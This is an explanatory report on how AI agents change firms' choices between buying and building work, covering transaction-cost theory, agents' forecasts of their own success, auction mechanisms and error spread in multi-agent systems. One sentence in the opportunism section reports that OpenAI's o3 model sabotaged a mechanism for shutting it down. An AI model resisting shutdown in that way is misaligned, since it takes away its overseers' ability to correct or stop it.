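*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* expects AI to lead firms to build more simple internal tools, such as reporting dashboards, and more of the custom software that sets them apart from competitors. Firms should still mostly buy regulated or critical systems, such as health records and core banking, because established vendors have certified products and a firm that builds its own bears the full consequences of failure. Many people expect a broader shift from buying software to making it, and an index of software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026 as investors worried that customers would have coding agents write the programs they used to buy. The paper considers this fear exaggerated for most kinds of business software.

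By common estimates, operation, maintenance and later changes also make up 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. If the share is 70%, halving the cost of development saves only 15% of the total, and vendors can use coding agents too.

The prediction about simple tools is odd under Williamson's theory, because a standard dashboard requires little specific investment and a firm should normally buy it. But AI has lowered the cost of production, and writing the program may now take less effort than choosing a vendor. Firms could therefore make more of their own software even if AI did nothing to improve management. The study is conceptual, though, and has no data on what firms have done.

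### Williamson's premises applied to agents

Williamson assumed that people cannot foresee everything and that some will exploit the gaps in a contract. The first assumption also holds for AI agents. An agent could easily draft a contract that covers thousands of possible events and still miss one that happens, such as a patent suit. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that designers give an agent to an incomplete contract, because designers can't specify everything they want either. A firm therefore has to deal with gaps in its instructions to its own agents as well as in its contracts with suppliers.

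Opportunism is harder to judge because buying from an outside agent carries two risks. The agent's owner may hide bad results for profit, as any supplier might, and the model itself may misbehave whoever owns it. A firm that runs its own agents avoids only the first risk. Hadfield and Koh suggest that good design could make monitoring unnecessary inside a firm, but they also warn that nobody can be sure what an agent is really optimizing. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

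Asset specificity takes a different form for AI agents. An agent can run in almost any data centre, and its owner can use the same computing power for another client tomorrow, so Williamson's plants and dies have few equivalents. But an agent with accumulated context (memory of past jobs, tuning, and tests built around one client's work) is the equivalent of his engineer who knows one firm's systems. Klein and Wieczorek describe agents that learn why certain contracts fail and which clauses delay negotiations, and they argue that a competitor could not reproduce this without the same records. They also expect clients to replace poor performers instantly because switching costs are low. Both claims are unlikely to be true of the same agent. After 30 company reports for one buyer, a supplier's agent may have learned which risks that buyer cares about, and a rival would have to learn them from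 scratch.

Copying weakens this dependence, but only for whoever controls the files. An agent's notes, unlike what a supplier's staff know, are stored in a file, and a firm that holds the file can give it to another agent the same day. The firm could therefore require a supplier to hand over its agent's notes after every job. Tuning is harder to transfer because it may work only with one model. Property-rights theory also suggests that a supplier that has to give away what it learns has less reason to learn.

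The more serious hold-up may come from the company that runs the agent through which a supplier reaches its buyers. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) considers firms that sell specialized AI tools, for fields such as law and accounting, through another company's general-purpose agent. That company can build its own version of a tool, direct customers to a rival's, or learn from how people use it. Open standards do not prevent this. OpenAI, for instance, ended its plugin program, which had featured a tool from Wolfram. Hydari and Muzaffar do not call this hold-up when the seller has no negotiated contract, but it discourages investment in much the same way, because a seller that expects to lose its customers will spend less on its tool.

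Firms that build their own software face a milder version of this problem. They depend on a model provider's prices, and the provider may see their code and business logic. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* considers this dependence less binding than dependence on a software vendor, because several providers offer comparable models and the firm keeps its code. The firm could also run an open model on its own machines, with some loss of quality. To switch, a seller that reaches its customers through one company's agent would need to find another company that has its own customers. Moving from a market to a hierarchy does little to help in either case, because the firm's own agents usually need an outside provider's model too.

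Code might solve an old problem in hierarchies by letting a head office credibly promise to leave a division alone. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents may be able to read each other's source code before they act. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical. Neither can gain by submitting something else, so both cooperate. Similarly, an operator could publish the code that sets a division's pay and show that it can't change the terms itself.

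This would work only if someone other than the operator controlled the code, because otherwise the operator could rewrite it. The code would also have to specify in advance when intervening is worthwhile. If it left out a case like the patent suit, the firm would be unable to redirect its agents when it needed to. The promise matters less when the operator owns every agent, because no agent then has an owner's incentives that the head office could destroy. This removes one cost of hierarchy and one benefit of markets.

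The illustrative cost curves show how these changes could offset one another. Without the hybrid, the switch from market to hierarchy came at a specificity of about 0.86. If agents make renegotiation easier and halve the rate at which the market's cost rises, the switch moves to 2. If they need less supervision and halve the hierarchy's starting cost, it moves to about 0.29. With both changes, the switch moves to about 0.67, so the firm would make slightly more in-house than before, even though buying had also become cheaper.

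### What firms have done so far

The best measurements come from legal services, one of the fields where Klein and Wieczorek expect outside specialists to gain. Among privately employed American lawyers, the share working in-house for companies outside the legal industry rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but only to 29.0% by 2024. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that industries that used AI more hired more in-house lawyers. One explanation they offer is that AI still can't complete complex legal work reliably. In an October 2026 test, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

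These employment figures predate the agents of 2025 and 2026, and they measure headcount rather than work done in-house. If a legal department used agents to double its output, it would have brought work in-house without hiring anyone, and these figures would not show it.

Some work did move from one outside supplier to another. In 2025, hours billed at 50 of the 100 highest-earning American law firms grew by only 0.1%, while midsize firms' hours grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. But companies were already moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI. Individuals changed their behaviour more. The share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for almost two decades. Relative to prisoners' petitions, the increase since 2022 was 6.6 percentage points. People who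 represent themselves are making a legal service instead of buying it, but some of them might otherwise not have gone to court, and the number of cases with lawyers on both sides also grew.

Figures on total AI use don't show who owns the agents. Weekly use of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but a firm's own orchestrator and an outside supplier would both add to that total. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) says AI may widen the gaps between firms if large firms with more intangible assets adopt it earlier and use it better. It calls for research that links records of firms' AI use to their output and organization.

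To settle the question, researchers would need to track the same kinds of work before and after firms adopt agents, recording how much of each kind a firm does itself, what that costs and what suppliers charge. He et al. treat the tokens that agents spend on messages to one another as a hierarchy's internal transaction costs. A firm could compare the cost of those tokens with what it spends on finding, contracting and checking outside agents. It could also replace a long-serving agent with a new one, once with the old agent's notes and once without. The loss in performance without the notes would measure how specific to the firm the old agent had become, and the difference between the two trials would show how much copying the notes reduces the firm's dependence on that agent.

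Purchase records would then help show which forecast is right. If agents have lowered the costs of markets more, firms should start buying subtasks that they used to do in-house and that depend on some knowledge of their business. If agents have lowered the costs of hierarchies more, firms should start doing standard work that they used to buy, even when they can't do it more cheaply than their suppliers.

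## Whether agents can price their own work

A market will assign work badly if the bids are wrong, however easy bargaining becomes. An agent's owner who offers to search court records for a fixed price has to forecast how likely the agent is to succeed and how much the attempt will cost. Human contractors base such forecasts on experience. A language model can produce both forecasts in seconds, and researchers have begun to compare them with the model's actual results.

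### What makes a forecast useful

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. To be useful, its bids must also distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Suppose an agent solves eight of ten tasks. If it states 80% for all ten, it is perfectly calibrated, but a buyer can't tell which tasks to give it. Stating 95% for the eight tasks it can solve and 20% for the other two would be far more helpful.

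The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Stating 80% every time gives 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while the more discriminating forecasts give 0.01. Researchers often convert this into a skill score, which measures the improvement over always stating the average success rate. The discriminating agent has a skill of 1 − 0.01/0.16 = 0.94, and the agent that always says 80% has a skill of zero. If an agent's skill is negative, a buyer who knows its average success rate should ignore its forecasts.

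### Six models and 93 coding tasks

MarketBench, a benchmark Fradkin and Krishnan published in April 2026, uses 93 problems that users reported in open-source Python software, each with its own tests. Six models received a description of each problem and predicted their chance of fixing it in one attempt and the total number of tokens they would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these predictions with runs in which the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work.

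| Model | Average stated chance | Actual pass rate | Tokens forecast (rounded) | Tokens used (rounded) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,800 | 56,000 | −0.111 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,800 | 35,800 | +0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,300 | 53,100 | +0.018 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,600 | 4,000 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,900 | 25,000 | −0.195 |
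| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,600 | 28,300 | −0.305 |

The models were about equally good at the work and differed mainly in their estimates of their own ability. Only the two Claude models' estimates had positive skill, and it was close to zero. For the other four, the buyer would have done better using each model's average performance than its estimates.

These models are now at least a generation old, and self-assessment may be improving. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that successive Claude models became better at forecasting their success on coding tasks. It also found that several models grew more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, so asking a model for a new estimate halfway through may not help.

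The direction of the error also seems to depend on the tasks. GPT-5.2 was underconfident on MarketBench. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested a coding version of it, GPT-5.2 Codex, on harder tasks, along with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models solved 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, respectively, and all three were overconfident. One explanation is that models adjust their forecasts too little for difficulty, so they underestimate their chances on easy tasks and overestimate them on hard ones. If so, a buyer can't just add 17 points to GPT-5.2's forecasts, because a correction that works on easy tasks would make the forecasts for hard ones less accurate.

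### Turning forecasts into bids

To see what these errors would cost in a market, Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bid at which each model would break even. A model that wins a task pays for its tokens, receives a fee if it succeeds and pays a penalty of $2 if it fails. With a stated chance of success *p*, its break-even bid is

*b* = (token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

Each model then faced a buyer whose maximum price was a random amount between $0 and $1. If the model bid below that maximum, it won the task and received the maximum as its fee. The best bid is the model's true break-even price, because a lower bid would only add jobs with an expected loss and a higher bid would forfeit profitable ones.

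Because of the penalty, winning these auctions depends mostly on a model's stated confidence. A model with 90% stated confidence and an expected token cost of $0.05 bids about $0.28. With 63% stated confidence and the same expected cost, it bids about $1.25, which is more than any buyer here will pay. A model cannot win a task if its stated confidence is below two-thirds, even if its tokens are free.

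| Model | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

The last column shows what each model would have earned if it had known which tasks it could solve and had declined the others. GPT-5.2 solved as many tasks as Gemini in the earlier runs, but it had so little confidence in its own success that it priced itself out of nearly every auction. Gemini was more confident, and so won most of the auctions and made the largest profit, although its forecasts had negative skill. The models did not bid against one another, so these figures show how much poor forecasts cost a seller but give little evidence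 about whether a buyer would end up with the wrong seller.

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate, the chance of success it usually stated and how far it tended to underestimate its token use. The models' average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to their actual pass rate of 79%. Their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and actual success rates after grouping similar forecasts, fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average profit barely changed, from $0.085 per task to $0.082.

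This is probably because the summary corrected the models' averages without helping them distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. Their skill as a group rose from −0.107 to −0.022, which is still no better than always stating the average. A buyer could have compiled the same summary, so bids based on it give the buyer little new information.

### Forecasting the cost

Token use is hard to forecast even for an agent that knows itself well. All six models underestimated it on average, and Gemini used 31 times what it had forecast. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a larger study of coding agents, found that their forecasts followed coarse trends but correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. Most of the cost came from text the agents read rather than text they wrote. This may be part of the difficulty, since an agent can't know before it starts how many files and error messages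 it will have to read.

Some of the variation is unpredictable. *TokenCast* (2026) cites evidence that two runs of the same task can differ in token use by up to 30 times. It proposes a forecast that is revised as the agent works, which would help an operator decide whether to stop a run but comes too late for a fixed-price bid.

However, a supplier doesn't need to predict the cost of each job. If the court-records search costs its owner $1 on most days and $30 on a few, the owner can charge slightly more than the average cost, as insurers do, and make a profit over several hundred searches. This favors large suppliers and standard work, for which an owner can learn the average. It works poorly for a one-off job such as assessing an unusual technology.

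Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that it may be better to ask agents for a schedule of prices and chances of success than for a single price. An agent's chance of success often rises with the amount it spends, so it could offer, for example, a 60% chance for $1, 75% for $5 and 80% for $40, and let the buyer choose. However, current models struggle to make one good forecast for each task, and a schedule would require several.

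### Bidding against a central router

A live test in the same study is the most direct comparison of bidding and central assignment. The six models bid on 50 of the 93 tasks. In each bid, a model stated its price and its chance of success, and the operator used both to calculate its own expected gain. The bid with the highest expected gain won, and if that model's fix failed, a different model could try once. The operator paid for all the computing, so this was an internal auction.

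Fradkin and Krishnan later replaced the bidding with a central router. GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks, the likely costs and summaries of each model's reputation, then assigned the work. The workers, time limits and tests stayed the same. They also ran the market twice more, adding each model's past record to its instructions in the final run.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, original run | 29 |
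| Market, repeat run | 23 |
| Market with past records | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, up to two attempts | 24 |

The market beat the router by two tasks in the original run and lost to it by four in the repeat, although the two runs had nominally the same setup. Chance variation in the bids, the order of second attempts and the work itself caused this six-task difference, which is larger than any gap between the market's average of 26 and the other arrangements. The router ran only once, and its result might have changed just as much in another run.

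The evidence that the market outperforms GPT-5.2 alone is no stronger. In the original run, the market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 did not, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market did not. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. By a standard calculation, reliably distinguishing between success rates of 46% and 54% would take about 600 tasks per arrangement, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same ones.

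Even if the market had clearly beaten GPT-5.2 alone, that would not have shown that bidding helped, because the market could also draw on six different models and give second attempts to a different model. The router could do both too. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that the variety of models probably mattered more than the bidding rule.

Tools for running the tests and revising a fix mattered more than either. In the live test, each attempt was a single fix made without them. With them, GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the same 50 tasks by itself. Another setup with more time solved 35, but used about 55 times as many tokens as the market.

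Calibration also depends on the agent's tools. GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63% was too low for an agent that could run tests and too high for one that couldn't. An accurate bid has to reflect the model's tools as well as its ability, and the agent's operator usually knows more about the tools than the model or the buyer does.

### Correcting overconfident bids

An auction tends to pick the bidder that has overestimated itself most, so errors in bids don't cancel out. Economists call this the winner's curse. It seems to have hurt MarketBench's repeat run, in which Gemini bid aggressively, won more of the work and often failed at it.

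To prevent this, Agora, the system by Zhou and colleagues, corrects each agent's stated confidence using past results. The correction reduced the calibration error of one model, Grok 4.1, from 0.222 to 0.023. On a strict measure of how well the system answered questions about scientific papers, the auction scored 46.9% with raw confidence, below the best single model's 48.2%, and 56.9% with corrected confidence.

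Bidding on raw confidence can still help. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, one model alone scored 44.1, the uncorrected auction 51.4 and the corrected one 54.3. Bidding probably helps most when the candidates have clearly different strengths. In the scientific papers test, one model was much better at finding the relevant passage and the other did better on the strict measure of reasoning, but the auction benefited from this difference only with corrected bids.

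Agora's lead over central routers was modest. It scored 71.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 69.3% for the best router, but it was learning from the correct answers as it went. Without them it scored 70.7%. Part of the gain also came from splitting the questions into steps, which a router could also do. On scientific coding, Agora did slightly worse than a simple rule that tried the weaker model first and switched to the stronger one when the weaker model's answers disagreed with each other.

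It is also unclear whether to call such a system a market or a hierarchy. Agora's operator holds the record of how each model has performed and uses it to override what the model reports. An orchestrator would do much the same if it asked its subagents how confident they were and then applied its own judgement.

### Paying for results

An outside supplier may also exaggerate on purpose. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, designed a payment rule that makes exaggeration unprofitable. In a reverse auction, sellers compete for a buyer's work. Each supplier reports its chance of success and its cost. The buyer scores each supplier by multiplying that chance by the value of the task and subtracting the cost, then gives the work to the supplier with the highest score. The winner receives the full value of the task only if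 the buyer accepts the work, but it pays the runner-up's score either way.

The two agents from the earlier example compete for a task worth 10. The strong agent costs 3 and succeeds 80% of the time, so it scores 8 − 3 = 5. The cheap agent costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time, so it scores 5 − 1 = 4. The strong agent wins and, on average, receives 8, pays 4 and spends 3, for a profit of 1.

Suppose the cheap agent claims a 70% chance of success. Its score rises to 6 and it wins the auction, but it still succeeds only half the time. On average it receives 5, pays the strong agent's score of 5 and spends 1, so it loses 1 per job and would have done better by telling the truth and losing the auction.

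The rule has two practical drawbacks. A winner whose work is rejected owes the buyer money, so suppliers have to deposit funds in advance. The buyer also needs competition, because when the strong agent wins, the buyer's average gain equals the runner-up's score, 4. If the strong agent were the only bidder, the buyer would pay the full value of the work and gain nothing, unless it set a minimum score.

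A payment rule can't improve a supplier's estimate of its own chance of success. If the cheap agent sincerely believed it had a 70% chance, it would bid the same way and take the same loss. Separate ownership helps because an owner who loses 1 on every job has good reason to find out why.

Suppliers also base their bids on their chance of satisfying the buyer's checker, which can differ from their chance of being right. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is limited by the combined size of the suppliers' forecasting errors and the checker's errors, so it approaches zero as those errors do.

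They tested the rule on records of 11 models from the GPT-4 era across six sets of questions. The language models did not bid; a small neural network for each model, trained on past results, made the forecasts. On a measure that averages quality over a range of costs, the auction beat five central methods on every set. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.8968 against 0.8965 on a common-sense test. The largest was 0.805 against 0.775, on programming.

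When Chen and colleagues gave the true outcome a 10% weight in each supplier's forecast, the score on a general knowledge test rose from 0.785 to 0.900. It rose only to 0.786 when they instead used a realistic source of private knowledge, the results of similar past questions. So suppliers that knew which questions they could answer would make the market much better, as its supporters claim, but past results on similar questions supplied very little of that knowledge.

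The auction was also easier to expand. As the number of models rose from 3 to 11, the buyer's computing time stayed nearly constant, while a central router had to be retrained. This helps a buyer that wants to try new agents often, though somebody still has to train a forecaster for each new model.

### Selling on unfinished work

All these auctions price a task that one agent can finish. When work passes through several stages, the payment for each stage should reflect how much it contributed. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses resale prices to determine this. Each agent buys the unfinished task, improves it and sells it to the next, and the last agent collects the customer's payment. Nobody has to assess the early stages, because an agent that does them well can sell its work for more.

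Suppose a customer will pay 100 for a short report on a company's lawsuits. A searcher finds the cases, an analyst assesses them and a writer produces the report. At each stage there is one rival whose costs are 10 higher. The most an agent can pay for the task is what it expects to sell it for, minus its own cost, and to win it has to bid just above its rival's limit. Ignoring that last fraction, the prices work out as follows:

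| Stage | Own cost | Sells for | Most it could pay | Rival's limit | Pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 20 | 55 | 35 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Analyst | 15 | 80 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| Writer | 10 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 10 |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. The writer will earn 100, so it can pay 80 for the analysis. That lets the analyst pay 55 for the list of cases, which lets the searcher pay 25 for the original job. Of the customer's 100, 45 covers costs, 30 is profit and 25 goes to the platform that put the job up for sale. If the searcher did careless work that made the analyst's job harder, analysts would bid less for its list, and the searcher would lose money even though the customer never saw the list.

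Earlier theory had assumed that every agent has an exact copy to compete with. In the example, each rival's limit would then equal the winner's, and every profit would be zero. Gemp and colleagues point out that nobody would join such a market, or willingly copy their own agent to create it. They therefore studied agents that do similar work at slightly different costs.

Too little competition is much worse than too much. If the writer's rival leaves, the writer no longer has to outbid anyone, so it offers only 1 for the analysis. The analyst would spend 15 to produce it, so it stops buying lists of cases. The searcher then has no customer and stops producing them. A report that is worth 100 and costs 45 to produce never gets written, and the writer earns nothing.

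Gemp and colleagues showed this in a simulated translation market. Each agent could translate one language into one other, and a job might need several steps. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent for each step, prices fell towards zero, agents early in the chain went bankrupt, and the failure spread until no jobs were completed. With several competing agents per step, the market recovered and jobs took the cheaper route through Spanish. Two competitors per step were enough for two of the four bidding methods tested, and all four methods worked with four competitors.

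This is hold-up again. The analyst has already spent 15 by the time it sells, so it must accept whatever the only buyer offers. The usual remedies, agreeing on a price before the analyst starts or having one firm own both agents, should work here too. A writer that expected to need analysts next month would also have a reason to pay them enough to survive, but the agents in the simulation considered only the current sale. The collapse is therefore a serious warning about one-off resale between specialized agents, but a weaker one about longer relationships.

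### What the resale market achieved

Gemp and colleagues then ran the market with language models. For their news task, they invented 1,000 corporate and scientific scandals, so that no model could answer from memory, and spread the facts of each across four document collections. To answer a question, the agents had to find a name in one collection that led to the next. Pairs of agents competed to search each collection, and another agent wrote the answer. A second task, HotpotQA, required finding two useful paragraphs among ten.

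The comparison was with a single agent that could search everything. Costs are in US cents per question:

| | News: success | News: cost | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Market of small-model agents | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Larger model alone | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

The small model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the larger one Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the news task, the market achieved most of the larger model's advantage at a tenth of its cost. On HotpotQA, it did no better than the small model alone and cost eight times as much.

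Gemp and colleagues accepted MarketBench's finding that language models judge themselves badly, so they gave each agent a small neural network to set prices in the model's place. The network learned from experience what an unfinished task was worth and how far below that to bid. In the version that worked best, an agent bid a smaller share of the task's value after each win and a larger share after each loss. A market of this kind depends heavily on bidders learning to bid well. With another common training method, the agents failed to raise their bids as competition grew, and success on the news task was only 40.0%, below that of the small model alone.

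It also depended on a central judge, another language model called the assessor. Before each auction, the assessor read the question and the evidence so far and rated from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be next. The bidding networks had little other input. The assessor accounted for about half the cost on the news task and about 94% on HotpotQA.

On the news task, the assessor's instructions were almost a plan. It was supposed to rate the answer-writing agent low until the system had the necessary facts, and to rate agents high if their collections held the missing facts. A system without prices could have used the same ratings to assign each step to the top-rated agent. Gemp and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 25-point gain came from the auction and how much from the assessor.

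The mathematics test offers a fairer comparison. Agents bid to propose, check or revise a solution, while another agent bid to submit it as it stood. Work stopped when submitting was worth more than another round. The auction solved 74.8% of the problems, with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. A central model that decided when to revise solved 72.6%, with an average of 0.24. The difference is statistically significant, but training may explain some of it, because the auction had learned from training problems and the central model had only its instructions.

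The market also handles only one step at a time, so the four research parts of the company report could not run in parallel.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses resale payments differently. Its agents don't price anything. Each new agent receives a fixed bid slightly above its rivals', which guarantees it at least one turn. The system adds altered copies of profitable agents and replaces bankrupt agents with altered versions of themselves. It uses prices to select better agents over time, so no agent needs to know its own abilities. The gains are less certain than the earlier figures suggested, because the 57% accuracy on math problems came from the best run. The average was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%.

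### Who should make the forecast

In these studies, useful forecasts of success mostly came from records of past work. A buyer or platform that sees the results of many suppliers can often forecast a supplier's success better than the supplier's own model can. But the supplier usually knows more than the buyer about its own costs, because it sees the bills.

That suggests asking suppliers only for a price and estimating quality centrally. *Markets, not planners* (Liu et al., 2026) takes this approach, according to Gemp and colleagues. Agents bid for tasks based on their own costs and can subcontract parts to others, while a single model estimates what the work is worth. Fradkin and Krishnan similarly favor scoring auctions that weigh each bid by the bidder's record.

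The firm could use its decoy companies to do this for the search of court records, without asking any agent how confident it was. But a new kind of task or a new supplier has no track record. An agent's forecast would be most valuable in those cases. None of these experiments has tested agents whose owners have real knowledge that the buyer lacks, such as an index built for another client.

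## How errors spread in each arrangement

Some parts of a report will be wrong however a firm assigns them. Whether a wrong part spoils the whole report depends on who sees it next, whether they can stop it, and whether they would have made the same mistake. Economists worked out much of the theory for human organizations in the 1980s.

### Two fallible screeners

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organizing people who sometimes misjudge projects. In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In their "polyarchy", a model of a market economy, two firms decide separately, so a project that one rejects can still go ahead at the other.

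Suppose each screener approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and the two make their mistakes independently.

| Whose approval a project needs | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One screener, working alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both screeners (hierarchy) | 0.8² = 64% | 0.3² = 9% |
| Either screener (polyarchy) | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |

The hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones. They differ only when the screeners disagree, which here happens on 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. The hierarchy rejects these projects and the polyarchy accepts them. If good and bad projects are equally common, rejecting them is better when the gain from a good project equals the loss from a bad one, but accepting them becomes better once the gain is more than about 1.3 times the loss.

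People may change their standards to suit the arrangement. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will recheck what it accepts and that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees. Sah and Stiglitz show that it should therefore be stricter than a bureau in a hierarchy. This can change which arrangement does better. With fixed standards, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example where both forms choose their best standards and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good. An AI screener applies whatever standard its operator gave it, so the fixed case is probably the better guide until someone changes its instructions.

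Sah and Stiglitz use "hierarchy" in a narrower sense than an orchestrator with subagents, because one operator can apply either rule to its own agents. In the company report, missing a lawsuit could be ruinous, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. The firm should therefore have two subagents search, and follow up anything either one finds. But it should require two approvals before an agent emails a customer. Committees offer intermediate rules, and Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988).

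In a market, no single screener can reject an idea for everyone, an advantage that one operator can't easily copy. If one buyer wrongly turns down an agent with a new way of searching court records, another may hire it. This helps the economy as a whole, but it doesn't help the first buyer with its report.

### The five-part report with a checker

Suppose each of the report's five parts has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, and one such error ruins the report. All five parts are right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so an unchecked report fails 22.6% of the time. If a checker finds and fixes three quarters of the errors, each part's chance of being wrong falls to 1.25%, and the report fails only 6.1% of the time.

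This assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose the orchestrator does the checking and has some chance of ruining the report itself, for example by dismissing the patent suit as minor. The checked report then succeeds with probability 0.939 × (1 − that chance), which is better than five unchecked workers as long as the chance is below about 17.6%.

The limit on the orchestrator's own chance of a ruinous mistake depends on what share of errors the checker catches. If it catches only half, the report fails 11.9% of the time and the limit is about 12.2%.

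A firm that buys all five parts can check them too, so this does not by itself favor hierarchy. The firm also needs an orchestrator, so most planning mistakes would happen in either arrangement. Only the extra mistakes that come from giving the orchestrator more control should count towards the 17.6%.

Leaving aside the checker's cost, the weakest assumption is that the parts go wrong independently. If the brief named the wrong company, all five parts would be wrong. If shared errors like this were the only kind and happened 5% of the time, the report would fail 5% of the time instead of 22.6%. But a checker working from the same brief might not catch any of them.

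### What 260 configurations showed

The scaling study by Kim and colleagues tested how much the arrangement matters in practice. It covered 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides a single agent, there were four arrangements of several agents:

- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
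- **Orchestrated:** a central agent assigns subtasks and checks the results.
- **Debate:** agents of equal standing exchange arguments in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Mixed:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

The table shows the worst and best of these four on each kind of task, relative to a single agent.

| Task | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% (independent) | +80.8% (orchestrated) |
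| Web research | −35% (independent) | +9.2% (debate) |
| Workplace tasks | −11% (independent) | +5.6% (debate) |
| Terminal commands | −19.2% (orchestrated) | +1.7% (independent) |
| Software engineering | −14.9% (independent) | −2.1% (mixed) |
| Planning in a game | −70.0% (independent) | −39.1% (mixed) |

On average, using several agents reduced performance by 0.3%. The orchestrated arrangement outperformed the others only on financial analysis, where different agents could examine regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. The results for software engineering and terminal commands are rough because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

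Some of the losses came from dividing work unnecessarily rather than from errors spreading between agents. To craft a wall in the planning game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent was needed, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

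Kim and colleagues also measured the overhead of each arrangement and how far errors grew in it:

| | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error factor (trace level) | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

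The overhead figures show how many more turns a system took than a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues sometimes describe them as counts of messages between agents, but independent agents exchange no messages and still have an overhead of 58%. All the arrangements had the same average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a system that took more turns had fewer tokens for each.

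Kim and colleagues estimated the error factors from the tokens in the records, or traces, of each run, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The factor of 17.2 for independent agents doesn't mean they failed 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed 53.4% of the time. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that failed, the factors were about 1.1 to 1.3. By the overall success rates in the table, independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and orchestrated agents 1.01 times as often.

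The trace-level factor did not significantly predict performance either, once a statistical model accounted for the other measures (*p* = 0.66). That test was weak because each arrangement had the same error factor on every task, so it could not show whether errors spread more on some tasks than on others. The rest of the coordination data added little. A simple statistical model based on the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results. Adding the coordination measures, the single agent's score and several interaction terms raised this to 37.3%.

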